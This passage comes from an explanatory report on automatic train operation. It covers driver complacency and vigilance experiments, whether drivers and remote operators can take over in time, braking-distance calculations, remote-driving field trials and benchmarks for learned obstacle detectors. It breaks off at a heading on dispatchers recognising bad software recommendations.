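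ETCS would catch the error if the restriction were in its data. But the journey profile may also include operational speed restrictions requested by the track operator or train company, and ETCS does not necessarily have those. If someone forgot to enter one, the driver might be the only safeguard. A cautious driver could brake whenever the software seemed late to brake, but would then repeatedly switch off a system that was mostly working properly.

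One reason to keep the display simple is that the driver is supposed to be looking outside, and a constantly changing speed plan could distract them from the track. A single line showing the next speed change and its distance might be a reasonable compromise, especially since the display already has this information for manual driving. Dressler and colleagues argue that drivers need clear screens to understand what ATO is doing and why.

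ERA's specification makes engaged ATO "responsible for driving the train", in the sense that it carries out the task. An employer or court could still hold the driver accountable for failing to correct a plan that the standard display does not show.

### What moves to the system at GoA3

At GoA3 the train has no driver, so ATO and other technical systems take over detecting people and obstacles. An attendant or the trackside system may start the train, depending on the railway. Under EUG's requirements for the higher grades, which are still in development, a train that loses an operating condition must stop as soon as automatic driving is due to disengage, because there is no longer a driver in the cab to drive manually.

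Some of the driver's duties are easy to write down, but the full list of those that need automating is still an open point in EUG's scenarios. For example, a Swedish driver may feel a jolt from a cracked rail, stop the train and call the dispatcher. A camera-based obstacle detector would not register the jolt, so GoA3 needs another sensor or a person to notice it.

The "not a safety critical system" label also becomes harder to defend. Engineers assign each railway function a safety integrity level based on how often it can fail without making the railway less safe. Higher levels make development slower and more expensive. The design for higher automation assumes the lowest level, Basic Integrity, for the module that drives the train, which also keeps the design compatible with GoA2.

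Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, could not confirm that this level was sufficient. Even after accounting for existing protections such as ETCS-style train protection, they concluded that the driving functions might need design changes. They analysed a specification, not trains in service, and their result does not show that the module is dangerous. But it suggests that engineers cannot simply reuse the GoA2 software on a train without a driver. An earlier project had already raised safety concerns about the driving functions, and Foreste and colleagues blame the remaining gaps on poor communication between designers and safety experts.

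Part of the driver's work may pass to the remote operator. Naumann and Dreßler, in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, also describe a GoA3 attendant with extra training who can drive the train from a tablet. The ARTE project tested tablet control on a model railway, a test track and public track, and found it workable, especially with staff on board. At GoA4, if the remote operator cannot solve a problem, a technician has to travel to the train. Naumann and Dreßler therefore think GoA4 will suit short movements first, such as from a depot to the first station.

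### Dividing a disruption between three parties

Saager and colleagues used a responsibility matrix to work through a case in which damage or an object blocks the line ahead of a driverless train. The matrix is a table that gives each party one of four roles in each task. "Responsible" parties do the work, "accountable" parties make sure it gets done, "consulted" parties review it before final acceptance, and "informed" parties hear about the result. The researchers worked through the case on paper for GoA3 and GoA4 and did not test it in a simulator or on a real train.

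The remote operator's first reaction is to end automatic driving and take remote control. The signaller is accountable for this because the paper gives that role legal responsibility. The automation counts as consulted, while crisis management and the safety centre are informed. For emergency braking, the revised matrix makes the remote operator responsible and the dispatcher accountable.

It is unclear what consulting the automation would involve. The operator would probably read the train's position, speed and fault messages, since a train cannot approve a decision the way a colleague can. If a learned detector had just missed the obstacle, its report of a clear track would be a poor basis for deciding what to do.

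The researchers also scored the roles, from 4 points for responsible down to 1 for informed and 0 for not involved. Across the whole disruption, the remote operator had 111 points and the dispatcher 104. Checking whether a fault signal was genuine scored highest of any task, at 18. This is plausible, since every later step depends on whether the fault is real. But the scores deserve little weight, because two consulted parties add as many points as one responsible party, and splitting a task into smaller steps raises the total without adding work. Also, only two experts reviewed the matrix, and Saager and colleagues call for more interviews and a check on the scoring.

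Emergency braking shows why roles need to be defined in more detail than a letter in a table. The remote operator may have a camera view of the track and only a few seconds to act, while the dispatcher may be rerouting other trains and unable to see the track. If the dispatcher must ensure that braking happens, the railway should let the operator brake first and report afterwards, because the train could use up its stopping distance while the operator waits for approval.

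## Do drivers become complacent when automation drives?

A GoA2 driver who has watched the software brake correctly for every speed restriction all year has little reason to expect it to miss the next one. The driver has become complacent if they now check the software less than its reliability warrants. In experiments, people seem to pay less attention to whatever the automation is handling. It is much less clear how often they miss a failure of the automation itself, because researchers have mostly planted failures in other parts of the train. All the experiments below took place in simulators, and none tested a machine-learned component.

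### How to measure complacency

Researchers can test for complacency by making the automation fail and recording which drivers notice. Suppose the software ignores an 80 km/h restriction. Researchers count how many drivers intervene and measure how long each one takes after the point where braking should have begun. They then give the same drivers a similar restriction in a manual run. If 19 out of 20 slow down in time when driving manually, but only 14 do when the software fails to brake, the automation has made drivers less likely to slow the train in time.

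This comparison still doesn't prove complacency, because a driver with a sensible routine will also miss some failures. If a fault shows on a gauge for 12 seconds, a driver who glances at the gauge every 15 seconds will catch it 80 percent of the time (12 ÷ 15) and miss it the rest of the time, even when wide awake and realistic about the equipment. To call this driver complacent, researchers would have to show that looking more often was worth the attention it took away from the track. Recording where drivers look helps because it measures their checking directly.

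False alarms matter as well. Signal detection theory, a standard method in this field, separates how well people can tell a fault from a normal reading from how willing they are to report one. The usual measure of the first is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of real faults that the driver reports, *F* is the share of normal readings that the driver wrongly reports as faults, and *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations.

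Suppose a driver at first catches 80 percent of faults with a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and an hour later catches 60 percent with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. Because *d*′ is about 2.1 both times, the driver can tell faults from normal readings as well as before, but now wants more evidence before reporting a fault. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10 percent, *d*′ would have fallen to 1.5, and the driver would have become worse at telling them apart.

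### Telling complacency from tiredness

A driver who misses a failure after two hours may be tired, bored, slower to spot rare events or too trusting. An observer in the cab could not easily tell which, and one often leads to another. Researchers need different evidence for each:

| State | What changes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The driver becomes tired and does most things less well | Sleepiness ratings or bodily signs of tiredness rise |
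| Boredom | The task offers too little to do and attention drifts | Performance recovers when the task becomes more varied, without any rest |
| Vigilance decrement | The driver detects fewer rare events as monitoring goes on | Detection is worse late in a run than early in it |
| Complacency | The driver checks the automation less than its reliability warrants | The driver looks too seldom at reliable automation and misses its failures, even early in a run |

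A railway that confuses complacency with fatigue may choose the wrong remedy, since a well-rested driver can still trust the software too much. ERA's *Human and Organisational Factors* (2022) includes a chart in which the nature of the task determines workload, which in turn affects effort, fatigue and performance. Brandenburger, who presented the chart, acknowledged that it was a simplification. It leaves out trust, so it doesn't account for a driver who has an ideal workload and feels fresh but is still complacent.

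The vigilance decrement has been studied the longest. Marinakos (1997), in *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*, traces it to Norman Mackworth's work for the Royal Air Force, which found that radar observers detected fewer submarines after about half an hour. Later laboratory work by Raja Parasuraman suggested that people become worse at telling signals from background mainly when they must compare each item with one they remember and the items come quickly. Otherwise, they mostly become less willing to report a signal. Faults in a train cab are rare and the gauges change slowly, so reduced willingness to report probably describes drivers better. This is partly reasonable, because most suspicions turn out to be wrong when faults are rare.

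### Two American experiments

The most detailed figures come from two experiments with the same family of simulators, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in the 1990s for the US Federal Railroad Administration, the national rail safety regulator. Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, describe the first, which is also the subject of Marinakos's thesis. They analysed results from 12 people, mostly MIT students, who had three hours of training. Each person drove three 45-minute round trips, one in each of these modes:

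- In manual mode, the person controlled the speed with a lever.
- In partly automated mode, a cruise control held whatever speed the person set, but the person had to brake.
- In fully automated mode, an autopilot followed the signals and speed limits, and the person supervised.

The autopilot followed programmed rules and is the closest of the three to GoA2.

The researchers planted two kinds of fault. In one, the current to a motor dropped to zero for 12 seconds. In the other, a wheel bearing heated up at almost twice the fastest normal rate for 20 seconds. Participants had to notice the gauge and press a reset key. Trips had two faults on average.

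| Mode | Faults detected, out of about 27 | Detection rate in first 15 minutes | Detection rate in last 15 minutes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 21 | 89% | 67% | 2 |
| Partly automated | 18 | 67% | 60% | 3 |
| Fully automated | 22 | 89% | 78% | 6 |

People therefore caught about as many faults under the autopilot as when driving by hand. The differences between modes were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out important ones. For example, 22 detections out of 27 would fit a true detection rate of about 60 to 90 percent.

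Detection did fall significantly over time, from 22 faults in the first third of the trips to 19 in the last. This happened in manual driving too, so automation can't have been the only cause. Marinakos and colleagues concluded that participants had become less willing to report a fault but no worse at recognising one. This fits Parasuraman's account, but the evidence is weak. Nobody raised a false alarm in the last third, and the researchers' index of willingness takes its most extreme value whenever there are no false alarms, even if people still catch most of the faults. The thesis also includes the caveat that a false alarm rate is hard to estimate in a realistic simulator, because nobody can count the opportunities for a false alarm.

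The researchers also paused the simulator at intervals, blanked the screens and asked participants about the train. Participants knew the most about its position, bearing temperature and motors when the autopilot was on, but the least about its speed. One said that with the autopilot on, "I could spend my time systematically checking all the information". The autopilot freed people to watch other gauges, and they paid less attention to speed, which it was controlling.

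The experiment couldn't test whether checking the speed less often was the start of complacency. Both planted faults were in the train's equipment and the autopilot itself kept working, so checking less may have been right. Marinakos and colleagues recognise this gap and point to research on cars, where drivers had more collisions when adaptive cruise control failed than when they drove by hand.

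Other features of the experiment probably made participants more alert than real drivers. They knew how many faults to expect and earned a bonus for spotting them quickly. Ten of the 12 found the autopilot mode the least work, but nine found it the most stressful. One described having to "jump from passively driving to actively driving" when something blocked the track. People who find automation stressful probably don't trust it blindly.

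Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, gave another 12 people from MIT six hours of training and then three sessions of about three hours, again with one mode per session. Their planted equipment faults were a loss of brake pressure and a motor failure. Average response times were as follows:

| Fault | Manual | Partly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure | 22.8 seconds | 32.7 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
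| Motor | 11.4 seconds | 20.1 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

Again, the autopilot made little difference, and drivers did worst with cruise control. Their slowest responses with it took about two minutes. For both faults, the spread of response times differed significantly between the modes and was by far the widest with cruise control. The researchers did not test whether the averages differed, because the standard test assumes similar spreads. A few very slow responses can strongly affect both the average and the spread, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

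Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggest that people using cruise control neglected the gauges because they looked outside more to find where they had to change the set speed. The driving mode made no significant difference to how quickly people responded to stalled cars at level crossings. In the later experiment, people stopped closer to the car under either form of automation than in manual mode.

Nine of Lanzilotta and Sheridan's 12 participants said they were least aware of the situation under the autopilot, but they responded to faults about as fast as in manual driving. Asking drivers how aware they feel is therefore a poor substitute for testing how they respond to faults.

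In the other experiment, a motor fault disappeared after 12 seconds, which is close to the average response time in this one. Participants might have noticed some of the "missed" faults if the faults had lasted a few seconds longer.

### An experiment in which the autopilot did worst

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues got a less reassuring result in *Level of automation* (2012). They trained 40 students to drive a fairly basic computer simulation of an intercity passenger train. Each student drove at one of four levels of automation: none, signals displayed in the cab, cab signals with automatic intervention against speeding, or an autopilot. A railway signal failed once in the first 10 minutes and once after more than an hour. The researchers measured how far the train was from the danger when the student began emergency braking.

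Students with the autopilot performed worst on average. Those with cab signals alone tended to do better than those with no automation, while those who also had speed intervention did about as well as those with none. Performance tended to decline with time only among the autopilot drivers, but this was a trend and is much weaker evidence than the average difference.

The signal failure comes closer to testing complacency than a hot bearing does, because responding to signals is part of the work that an autopilot takes over. But the distance at which someone brakes depends on noticing, understanding and deciding, so it can't distinguish poor attention from poor understanding of the automation. A student who noticed the failure four seconds late would get the same score as one who saw it at once but spent four seconds wondering whether the autopilot would deal with it.

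The late failure also came after an early one, so the students already knew that signals could fail. A real driver may go years without seeing one fail. The early failure probably made the autopilot group more alert than real drivers would be in service.

### Why the results may conflict

The results probably differ because the experiments planted failures in different places. An autopilot frees people to watch the motor and bearing gauges, so they may find faults there at least as often as in manual driving. It also takes over speed and signals, so they watch those less and respond later when something goes wrong. If this is right, the American results and those of Spring and colleagues are largely consistent, and the average effect of automation on "attention" is not very useful to a railway, which would need to know which failures its drivers are now less likely to notice.

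How much else a person has to do probably matters too. Marinakos cites earlier research in which people monitored an automated system about as well as a manually controlled one when monitoring was their only job, but had trouble when they were doing several jobs at once. The students supervising the autopilot had little else to do. Those with cruise control had to set the speed with keyboard keys and brake with a lever. Many complained about it, so an awkward design may partly explain their poor results.

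Partial automation did worst in the American experiments, but this does not show that GoA2 is more dangerous than both less and more automation. The partial automation they tested left the driver to choose every speed, whereas GoA2 software does that itself. A GoA2 driver also has to attend to the track, the display, the doors and the radio. That is more than the students with the autopilot had to do, and it may be enough to bring back the problem of doing several jobs at once.

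The American participants earned money for finding faults they knew would come, which could explain some of the remaining difference. Brandenburger (2021), in *Remote Control of Automation*, notes that researchers have reported worse handling of failures as automation increases, particularly in control rooms, but have also stressed that the effect depends on the workplace. Results could therefore easily differ between a student's desk and a locomotive cab.

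### Evidence from working drivers

Results from students may not apply to professional train drivers. Large, Golightly and Taylor, in *Train driving simulator studies*, point out that earlier claims that novices drive much like professionals relied on a few crude indicators, such as speeding and passing stop signals. They compared 13 novices with 7 experienced drivers in more detail. Experience could help or hurt when drivers supervise automation. Drivers who know a line well will notice when the train is late to brake, but they may also watch less closely because they have seen the software brake correctly many times.

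Two German simulator studies used train drivers. In *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) measured how quickly 26 drivers reacted to critical events under manual and automatic speed control, and examined the role of expertise. Using drivers avoids the problem of student participants, but a reaction time still can't show whether a slow driver trusted the automation too much, was tired or simply needed longer to decide. Differences in reaction time between experienced and newer drivers are also ambiguous, because the two groups may differ in age and habits as well as in trust.

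Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, studied fatigue in 26 drivers in manual and automated driving, using physiological measurements and the drivers' own ratings. Fatigue rose significantly during the two-hour study. Fatigue could therefore make drivers worse at monitoring within a single shift, even if they trusted the software no more than before. Researchers who introduced the only failure at the end of an experiment might mistake this for complacency. Introducing failures both early and late would help to distinguish fatigue from complacency.

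Low workload may contribute to complacency. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger and Thomas-Friedrich found that automation lowered overall workload for both drivers and signallers. They measured workload against each person's own optimum, which is sensible because less work helps an overloaded driver but may leave an underused one bored. Automation may also increase other people's workload. Julia Lo of the track operator ProRail and three co-authors describe a Dutch simulation in a chapter of the report by Dressler and colleagues. Workload rose for the controllers on the ground because the ATO information did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures.

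More recent work has focused on detecting tired or inattentive drivers. *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers* (Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably sensors could detect low vigilance in 14 professional drivers in a GoA2 simulator. Such sensors might detect a drowsy driver but would probably miss a complacent one, who can be wide awake and looking at the scenery.

Automatic train operation (ATO) has begun to take over some of the driving on China's high-speed trains, leaving drivers mainly to supervise. In *The application of an RGB-D camera*, Shen and Guo propose using a camera that records depth as well as colour to track where these drivers look. A test of complacency needs this kind of data, but researchers would also have to decide how often a driver should look at each instrument, and introduce some failures to find out the consequences of neglecting one.

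*High-speed train drivers' human error under fatigue and stress* covers 1,391 male drivers from eight Chinese railway bureaus, a far larger sample than in any of the experiments. It links fatigue and stress to more errors, partly because tired and stressed drivers were less aware of the situation. But a survey can't establish what caused the errors, and this one did not compare manual with automatic driving. It gives good reason to worry about tired drivers in general, but little information about whether ATO makes drivers complacent.

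Drivers in a very small American project made some of the most relevant errors. The Federal Railroad Administration (2017) describes simulator runs in which three professional drivers covered 17 miles with two systems. Trip Optimizer works the locomotive's controls to follow a speed plan calculated to save fuel, and Positive Train Control is the American form of train protection. A Federal Railroad Administration presentation (2020) on scenarios with the same systems lists three main errors: missing a change in the automation's mode, failing to stop at a level crossing where a stop was required, and speeding.

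A driver who misses a mode change may think the software is still driving when it has handed back control. The cause could be complacency or a display that makes the change hard to see, and the presentation recommends adding a sound. European ATO already sounds a warning when it disengages, so this error may be less common there. A sample of three drivers can show that the error is possible but is far too small to show how often it happens.

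### What this means for learned systems

The longest experimental sessions lasted about three hours, and participants had known the automation for days at most, far less time than a driver's career. Marinakos and colleagues planted a fault about every 22 minutes, which they considered rare. If a railway's software needed correcting once in 500 hours of driving, its drivers would see a failure about 1,300 times less often than that. The results don't show how well people monitor after a year of such reliability, and this is hard to study in real service because planting failures in a passenger train is unsafe.

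Learned components can fail without any sign on the display, a problem that none of these experiments covers. In the American studies, every equipment fault showed on a gauge. But when a camera-based detector misses a person on the track, the display looks the same as when the track is clear, so the driver has to spot the person by looking outside. A detection rate of 80 percent for motor faults therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often drivers would notice obstacles that the detector missed.

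When automation follows rules, drivers who know those rules can also save their attention for the moments when they are likely to have to intervene. A learned detector's errors don't follow such rules, so drivers would have to stay attentive all the time, which the vigilance research suggests people do badly.

Experience may even lead drivers to overestimate a detector's reliability. Suppose a detector misses one hazard in 100 and a driver encounters 20 hazards a year. The chance of seeing no miss in three years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, so more than half of such drivers would reasonably conclude that the detector was better than it is. False alarms, such as braking for a plastic bag, would remind them that it makes mistakes, but would not show them how often it misses a person.

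It seems safest to assume that drivers will monitor a learned system no better than the people in these experiments monitored rule-based ones, and quite possibly worse. The evidence doesn't show how much worse. To measure that, researchers would have to let working drivers use a detector for months, then make it miss something in a simulator and count how many drivers brake.

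## Can a driver or remote operator take over in time?

A driver who spots a hazard that the software has missed may still hit it, because a fast train can need more than a kilometre to stop. Noticing the problem, understanding it, acting on the controls and braking each take time. Anyone who knows a train's speed and brakes can calculate its braking distance. Researchers have used simulators to measure how long people take to notice a problem when driving by hand, but they have hardly measured how long people take to understand a failure of the automation. Pulling a brake lever takes a moment, but a field trial in the Netherlands showed that typing a correction can take far too long.

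### Noticing an object 800 metres ahead

Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, measured how quickly 43 professional drivers noticed objects on or beside the track in two simulators, one at the Technical University of Berlin and one at the German Aerospace Center. Cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The cubes measured 90 or 180 centimetres, roughly the height of a child or an adult, and were either the bright orange of a safety vest or a brownish orange with about half the contrast. The researchers analysed 690 reactions at 40, 100 and 160 km/h.

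Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 seconds for a large, bright cube at 160 km/h to 15.7 seconds for a small, faint one at 40 km/h. These averages are geometric means, which a few very slow reactions distort less than they would an ordinary average. Size had the largest effect, with drivers taking about four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest. Low contrast lengthened reaction times by 25 percent. Compared with reactions at 100 km/h, those at 40 km/h took 136 percent longer and those at 160 km/h took 29 percent less time.

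The fastest times probably make the drivers seem quicker than they are, because every average under two seconds came from the simulator that showed the cubes too large. A 180-centimetre cube 800 metres away should span about 7.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of the driver's view. It spanned 7.6 in the Berlin simulator but 13.4 in the other, where it looked as big as a three-metre object would.

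A driver who reacts faster at high speed does not necessarily notice the object from farther away. For the smallest, faint cube, the average reaction time was 11.05 seconds at 40 km/h, 7.77 at 100 km/h and 4.78 at 160 km/h. The train covers between 120 and 220 metres in those times, so the cube was still roughly 580 to 680 metres away. One explanation Cogan and colleagues give is that drivers may have noticed the cube once it looked big enough, which happens sooner on a faster train. They also suggest that drivers look farther up the track at higher speeds.

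These drivers were driving by hand, not supervising automation, and they knew that cubes would appear. The researchers had told them there was no risk of a collision and asked them to react to every cube without judging whether it was dangerous. The time they took to sound the horn therefore shows how quickly they noticed a cube, but includes little of the time needed to understand a hazard and decide what to do. The runs were also short, on straight track with a clear view, and the drivers reported staying fairly alert. A driver whose attention has declined after several hours of a shift with the software driving would probably be slower, though nobody has used this test to measure by how much.

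### Can the train still stop?

The distance a train needs is

*D* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the driver brakes and *b* is its deceleration. The table assumes a steady 0.7 metres per second squared, brakes that act at once, and a driver who brakes at the moment when drivers in the experiment sounded the horn. The reaction times are those for the smallest, faint cube.

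| Speed | Average reaction | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Result if the object is 800 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 11.05 s | 123 m | 88 m | Stops with 589 m to spare |
| 100 km/h | 7.77 s | 216 m | 551 m | Stops with 33 m to spare |
| 160 km/h | 4.78 s | 212 m | 1,411 m | Needs another 823 m |

At 160 km/h, no driver could react fast enough to stop before hitting the cube 800 metres ahead. A driver who braked the instant it appeared would still hit it at about 105 km/h, and one who took 4.78 seconds to react would hit it at about 122 km/h. Even a train that slowed at 1.1 metres per second squared would need about 900 metres to stop. At the 0.7 metres per second squared assumed here, a train going faster than about 120 km/h cannot stop within 800 metres.

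Braking is still worthwhile because it makes the impact less violent. If the obstacle is a person, the horn may help more than the brakes, because the person would have about 15 seconds to get off the track after hearing it.

At 100 km/h the outcome depends on the driver. The train covers the 33 metres to spare in 1.2 seconds, so a driver who takes more than about 9 seconds to react will hit the object. Reaction times in that condition had a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, which suggests that perhaps a third were too slow. Even a driver with an average reaction time would hit the object at around 20 km/h after spending two more seconds wondering whether the software was about to brake.

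At 40 km/h, even the slowest average response in the experiment, 15.7 seconds, would let the train stop within about 265 metres. That leaves ample room if the driver can see that far ahead. If fog or a curve cuts the view to 100 metres, the driver has about one second to react, so it is sensible to drive more slowly.

### Which failures a person can rescue

A person can take over in time if the train is moving slowly or the software's mistake becomes visible early. A driver who knows the line and sees that ATO has not begun to brake for a distant red signal may have plenty of time to act. When ATO disengages because an operating condition is no longer met, the train brakes by itself if the driver does nothing, so a slow response mostly causes a delay.

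A machine could do better than a person in a fairly narrow range of speeds. A detector that recognised the small, faint cube at 800 metres and applied the brakes within one second could stop the train from about 118 km/h, compared with about 102 km/h for a driver with the average reaction time. The gain would be larger with shorter sight lines, where a few seconds of hesitation use up most of the available distance.

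Above those speeds, even an ideal detector on the train would pick up an object too late for the train to stop. The same is true at 100 km/h if someone steps out 200 metres ahead. The railway has to keep people and vehicles off the line with fences and level crossing barriers, or detect them with trackside equipment that can warn a train several kilometres away. The driver cannot prevent these collisions, even if made responsible for them.

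### Should a learned detector have to match a driver?

Railways that want to run trains without drivers need to decide how good an obstacle detector must be. European rules require anyone who introduces a new or significantly changed system to show that its risks are justifiable, but they do not set the distance at which a camera must recognise a child. Cogan and colleagues want their results to help set a human benchmark, which would require the detector to be at least as safe as a driver doing the same task.

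The main argument for judging a detector against human drivers is that society already accepts railways with human drivers. Engineers can also test the comparison by presenting the detector with the same objects at the same distances as the drivers. Accident statistics are a poor alternative because they leave out most near misses.

In *Train Driver Visual Performance*, Cogan and Milius tested 18 drivers in a simulator and estimated the probability that a driver had still not reacted after a given time. This probability is a more useful benchmark than an average reaction time, because the slowest reactions cause most of the collisions. A railway could use it to require, for example, that a detector be no more likely than a driver to have missed an object after 10 seconds.

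There are good arguments against relying on such figures. Drivers who expect cubes on a clear day may do much better than drivers in service, so the benchmark could be too strict and keep out a detector that would save lives. The benchmark could also be too lenient, because at 160 km/h a detector could match the driver and still fail to prevent the collision.

Learned detectors are also more likely than drivers to repeat the same mistake across trains. The driver of the next train will probably see an obstacle that an inattentive driver missed, but if a detector misses a person in dark clothing in fog, every train with the same software may miss that person. Two systems with the same average error rate could therefore carry very different risks.

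A Dutch field trial shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) tested a learned obstacle detector on a passenger train that drove itself between Hengelo and Enschede 49 times in the summer of 2025, with a safety driver on board. In separate tests with the train standing still, the equipment consistently detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at up to 50 metres with a stereo camera and up to 70 metres with lidar. Drivers in the German simulators noticed a small, faint cube at around 600 metres, so a benchmark based on detection distance would rule this detector out.

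However, the detector only has to detect obstacles far enough away for the train to stop. Braakman and colleagues calculated that a range of 50 metres is enough at up to 34 km/h, assuming a one-second delay and a deceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared. With the deceleration of 0.7 used above, the limit would be about 28 km/h. Both speeds are above the 20 km/h limit in the shunting yard, where the researchers reported no missed obstacles, although the model did miss some distant or crowded objects in its validation images. It might therefore be fairer to test whether the detector can stop the train for everything that an attentive driver could have stopped for on the same track at the same speed.

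A detector with a range of only 50 metres has to apply the brakes itself, because if it only warned the driver, a train at 34 km/h would travel 19 of those metres during a two-second response, before braking began. Railway PRO's *GoA4 shunting locomotive demonstration* describes a detector with a longer range, which was effective at up to 500 metres.

### Taking over a train that has already stopped

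On a driverless train, the remote operator is the fallback, as in Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2025). If the train first stops by itself, the operator can take several minutes to work out what has happened.

In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, Cogan and Milius (2023) tested this arrangement in simulators. In the first round of tests, 13 students took over a train that had stopped after a malfunction and drove it about 9 kilometres at 40 km/h while watching for obstacles. Each made the trip twice, once using a desk with levers like a locomotive's and once using a joystick. They preferred the desk and often asked for sounds from the train.

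A second round involved 26 people: 7 train drivers, 11 dispatchers or signallers, and 8 students or university staff. They watched a map of the area for two or three minutes until a display showed a sensor failure and instructions for responding. They then confirmed the transfer of control and drove to the next station. An experimenter in the room switched the train between automatic and manual modes, so the test used no working automation, learned or rule-based.

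The participants found the job easy. On a workload scale that runs to 100, drivers averaged 26, signallers 38 and the others 27, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three groups rated their own awareness of the situation above 70 percent. Drivers were more sceptical than signallers and rated the controls lower. Their scepticism may be the more informative result, because drivers know better how much they lose at a desk without the feel and sound of a train.

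This is encouraging evidence that people can learn to bring a stopped train to a station, but very weak evidence about whether they can take over in time. Cogan and Milius did not measure how long participants took to gain control, and the video had no transmission delay. The display also diagnosed the fault for participants, whereas a real operator might see only that the train had stopped and that two sensors gave conflicting readings.

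### Driving a real train from 120 kilometres away

Drivers did worse on a real line than these results might suggest. In *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), qualified drivers controlled a passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede from a desk in Utrecht, about 120 kilometres away. They made 92 runs at up to 125 km/h, using camera images and no ATO, with a safety driver on board. Each was new to remote driving and had three training runs.

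The video usually reached the desk with a delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds. A train at 125 km/h travels 5 to 7 metres in that time, which is small compared with a braking distance of several hundred metres. During occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds, it would travel about 42 metres, which could matter near a signal. If the connection failed for more than two seconds, the train applied its full service brake. Nobody varied the delay deliberately, so the trial can't show how much more delay drivers could tolerate.

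Unlike a remote car driver, a remote train driver does not have to steer. In car simulators, added delay has made people drive worse and find the task more demanding. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes the remote operation of automated road vehicles as critically dependent on both delay and video quality.

Missing physical cues seem to have caused more trouble than delay did. Several drivers reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and explained that they could not feel the train's acceleration as they would in the cab. They also found it hard to judge distances and when to brake. Their average stopping error at one station was only 0.3 metres, but this figure is misleading because stopping short and overrunning cancel out. Some stops were more than 20 metres off. Two of the seven drivers whose questionnaire answers were reported had symptoms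 suggesting mild motion sickness.

The most serious incident was a failure of understanding, in which a remote driver mistook a red signal for yellow. He had just been complimented on his driving and had begun to drive less cautiously. He passed a yellow signal without consciously registering it, then hesitated over the next one before deciding it was also yellow and announcing this to the staff on the train. The safety driver stopped the train before the signal. Red and yellow looked alike on the cameras, and drivers on the train could generally identify signals sooner than those at the desk. The safety driver also had to intervene once when a remote driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal.

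Braakman and colleagues expect better cameras and longer training to help, which is reasonable for a prototype. But the trial deliberately excluded equipment failures and emergencies, even though a fallback operator would be needed mainly when something had gone wrong. Most runs also took place in daylight and good weather.

### One second to correct a misread signal

In another part of the Dutch project, the remote driver supervised a train that drove itself at GoA2. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (*Results of remotely monitored stabling*, 2026) added image recognition, apparently a learned component, to read trackside signals. The remote driver could confirm each reading or correct it on a keypad.

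The system could reliably interpret a signal only 30 to 40 metres before the train passed it. At 125 km/h that leaves about one second. Drivers generally could not complete the required steps in that time: reading the proposal, comparing it with the video, entering the right colour and number, indicating whether either was flashing, and confirming.

Braakman and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or a speed of 80 to 100 km/h. Slowing down would not help much on its own, because even at 80 km/h the train covers the same 30 to 40 metres in less than two seconds. The design makes a person responsible for correcting the software but usually gives that person too little time. A safer design might have the train assume the most restrictive signal until the driver confirms a less restrictive one, though this would cause some unnecessary braking.

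Stopping the train was much easier. Remote drivers could always disengage ATO by braking, and one did so at a red signal when the software had not started to brake. This might have been harder at a higher speed or with less room to stop. Both remote drivers in this trial said they hesitated to supervise ATO from a distance when it ran close to its limits. Both were very experienced with the equipment, but one still admitted being more easily distracted than when driving by hand.

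### One operator and several trains

Remote operation saves few staff if every train needs its own operator. *Control centre development for Automatic Train Operations* describes a centre that supervises a whole fleet and takes direct control of individual trains when necessary. Naumann and Dreßler warn that watching a reliable system all day would be monotonous. They propose an on-call job in which operators do other railway work until an alarm sounds.

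The on-call operator would be less bored but would know nothing about the train when the alarm sounded. Before moving it, they would have to find out where it was, which way it was facing, what had failed and which movements the signaller had authorised. Remote drivers in the Dutch trials ignored the map on their desk because they drove the same train all day. Braakman and colleagues expect the map to become more useful when drivers have to switch between trains. None of these trials tested how much longer takeover would take if one person had two trains that needed help at once.

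A train that needs help may have to wait while the operator helps another. Suppose one operator covers 20 trains, each train needs help once in 50 hours, and each case takes half an hour. The operator is then busy about 20 percent of the time, so if calls come independently, about one in five will have to wait. With 40 trains, it would be about two in five. The waiting trains would be standing still, so the delay would not normally cause a collision, but each train might be blocking a line.

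However, failures may not be independent. A faulty software update could stop many trains on the same morning. During the Dutch trials, a music festival with 17,500 visitors overloaded the mobile network near Enschede, and the train repeatedly lost its connection at the same place. In a driverless fleet, every train passing the festival could stop there, and the operator could not move any of them without a connection.

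## Can dispatchers and signallers tell when the software is wrong?

A remote operator usually learns that something is wrong because the train has stopped, but dispatchers and signallers often get no such sign. If software sends the wrong train first, both trains keep moving, the signals work normally and the screen looks much as it would after a good decision.

British studies suggest that experienced signallers learn where a rule-based system tends to go wrong and step in before it does. But the studies don't show how many errors signallers miss. To find out, researchers would have to plant bad decisions and count how many the staff caught, as the driver experiments did with motor faults. None of the British, Dutch or European projects described here has reported such a test.

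### Why a bad recommendation is hard to recognise

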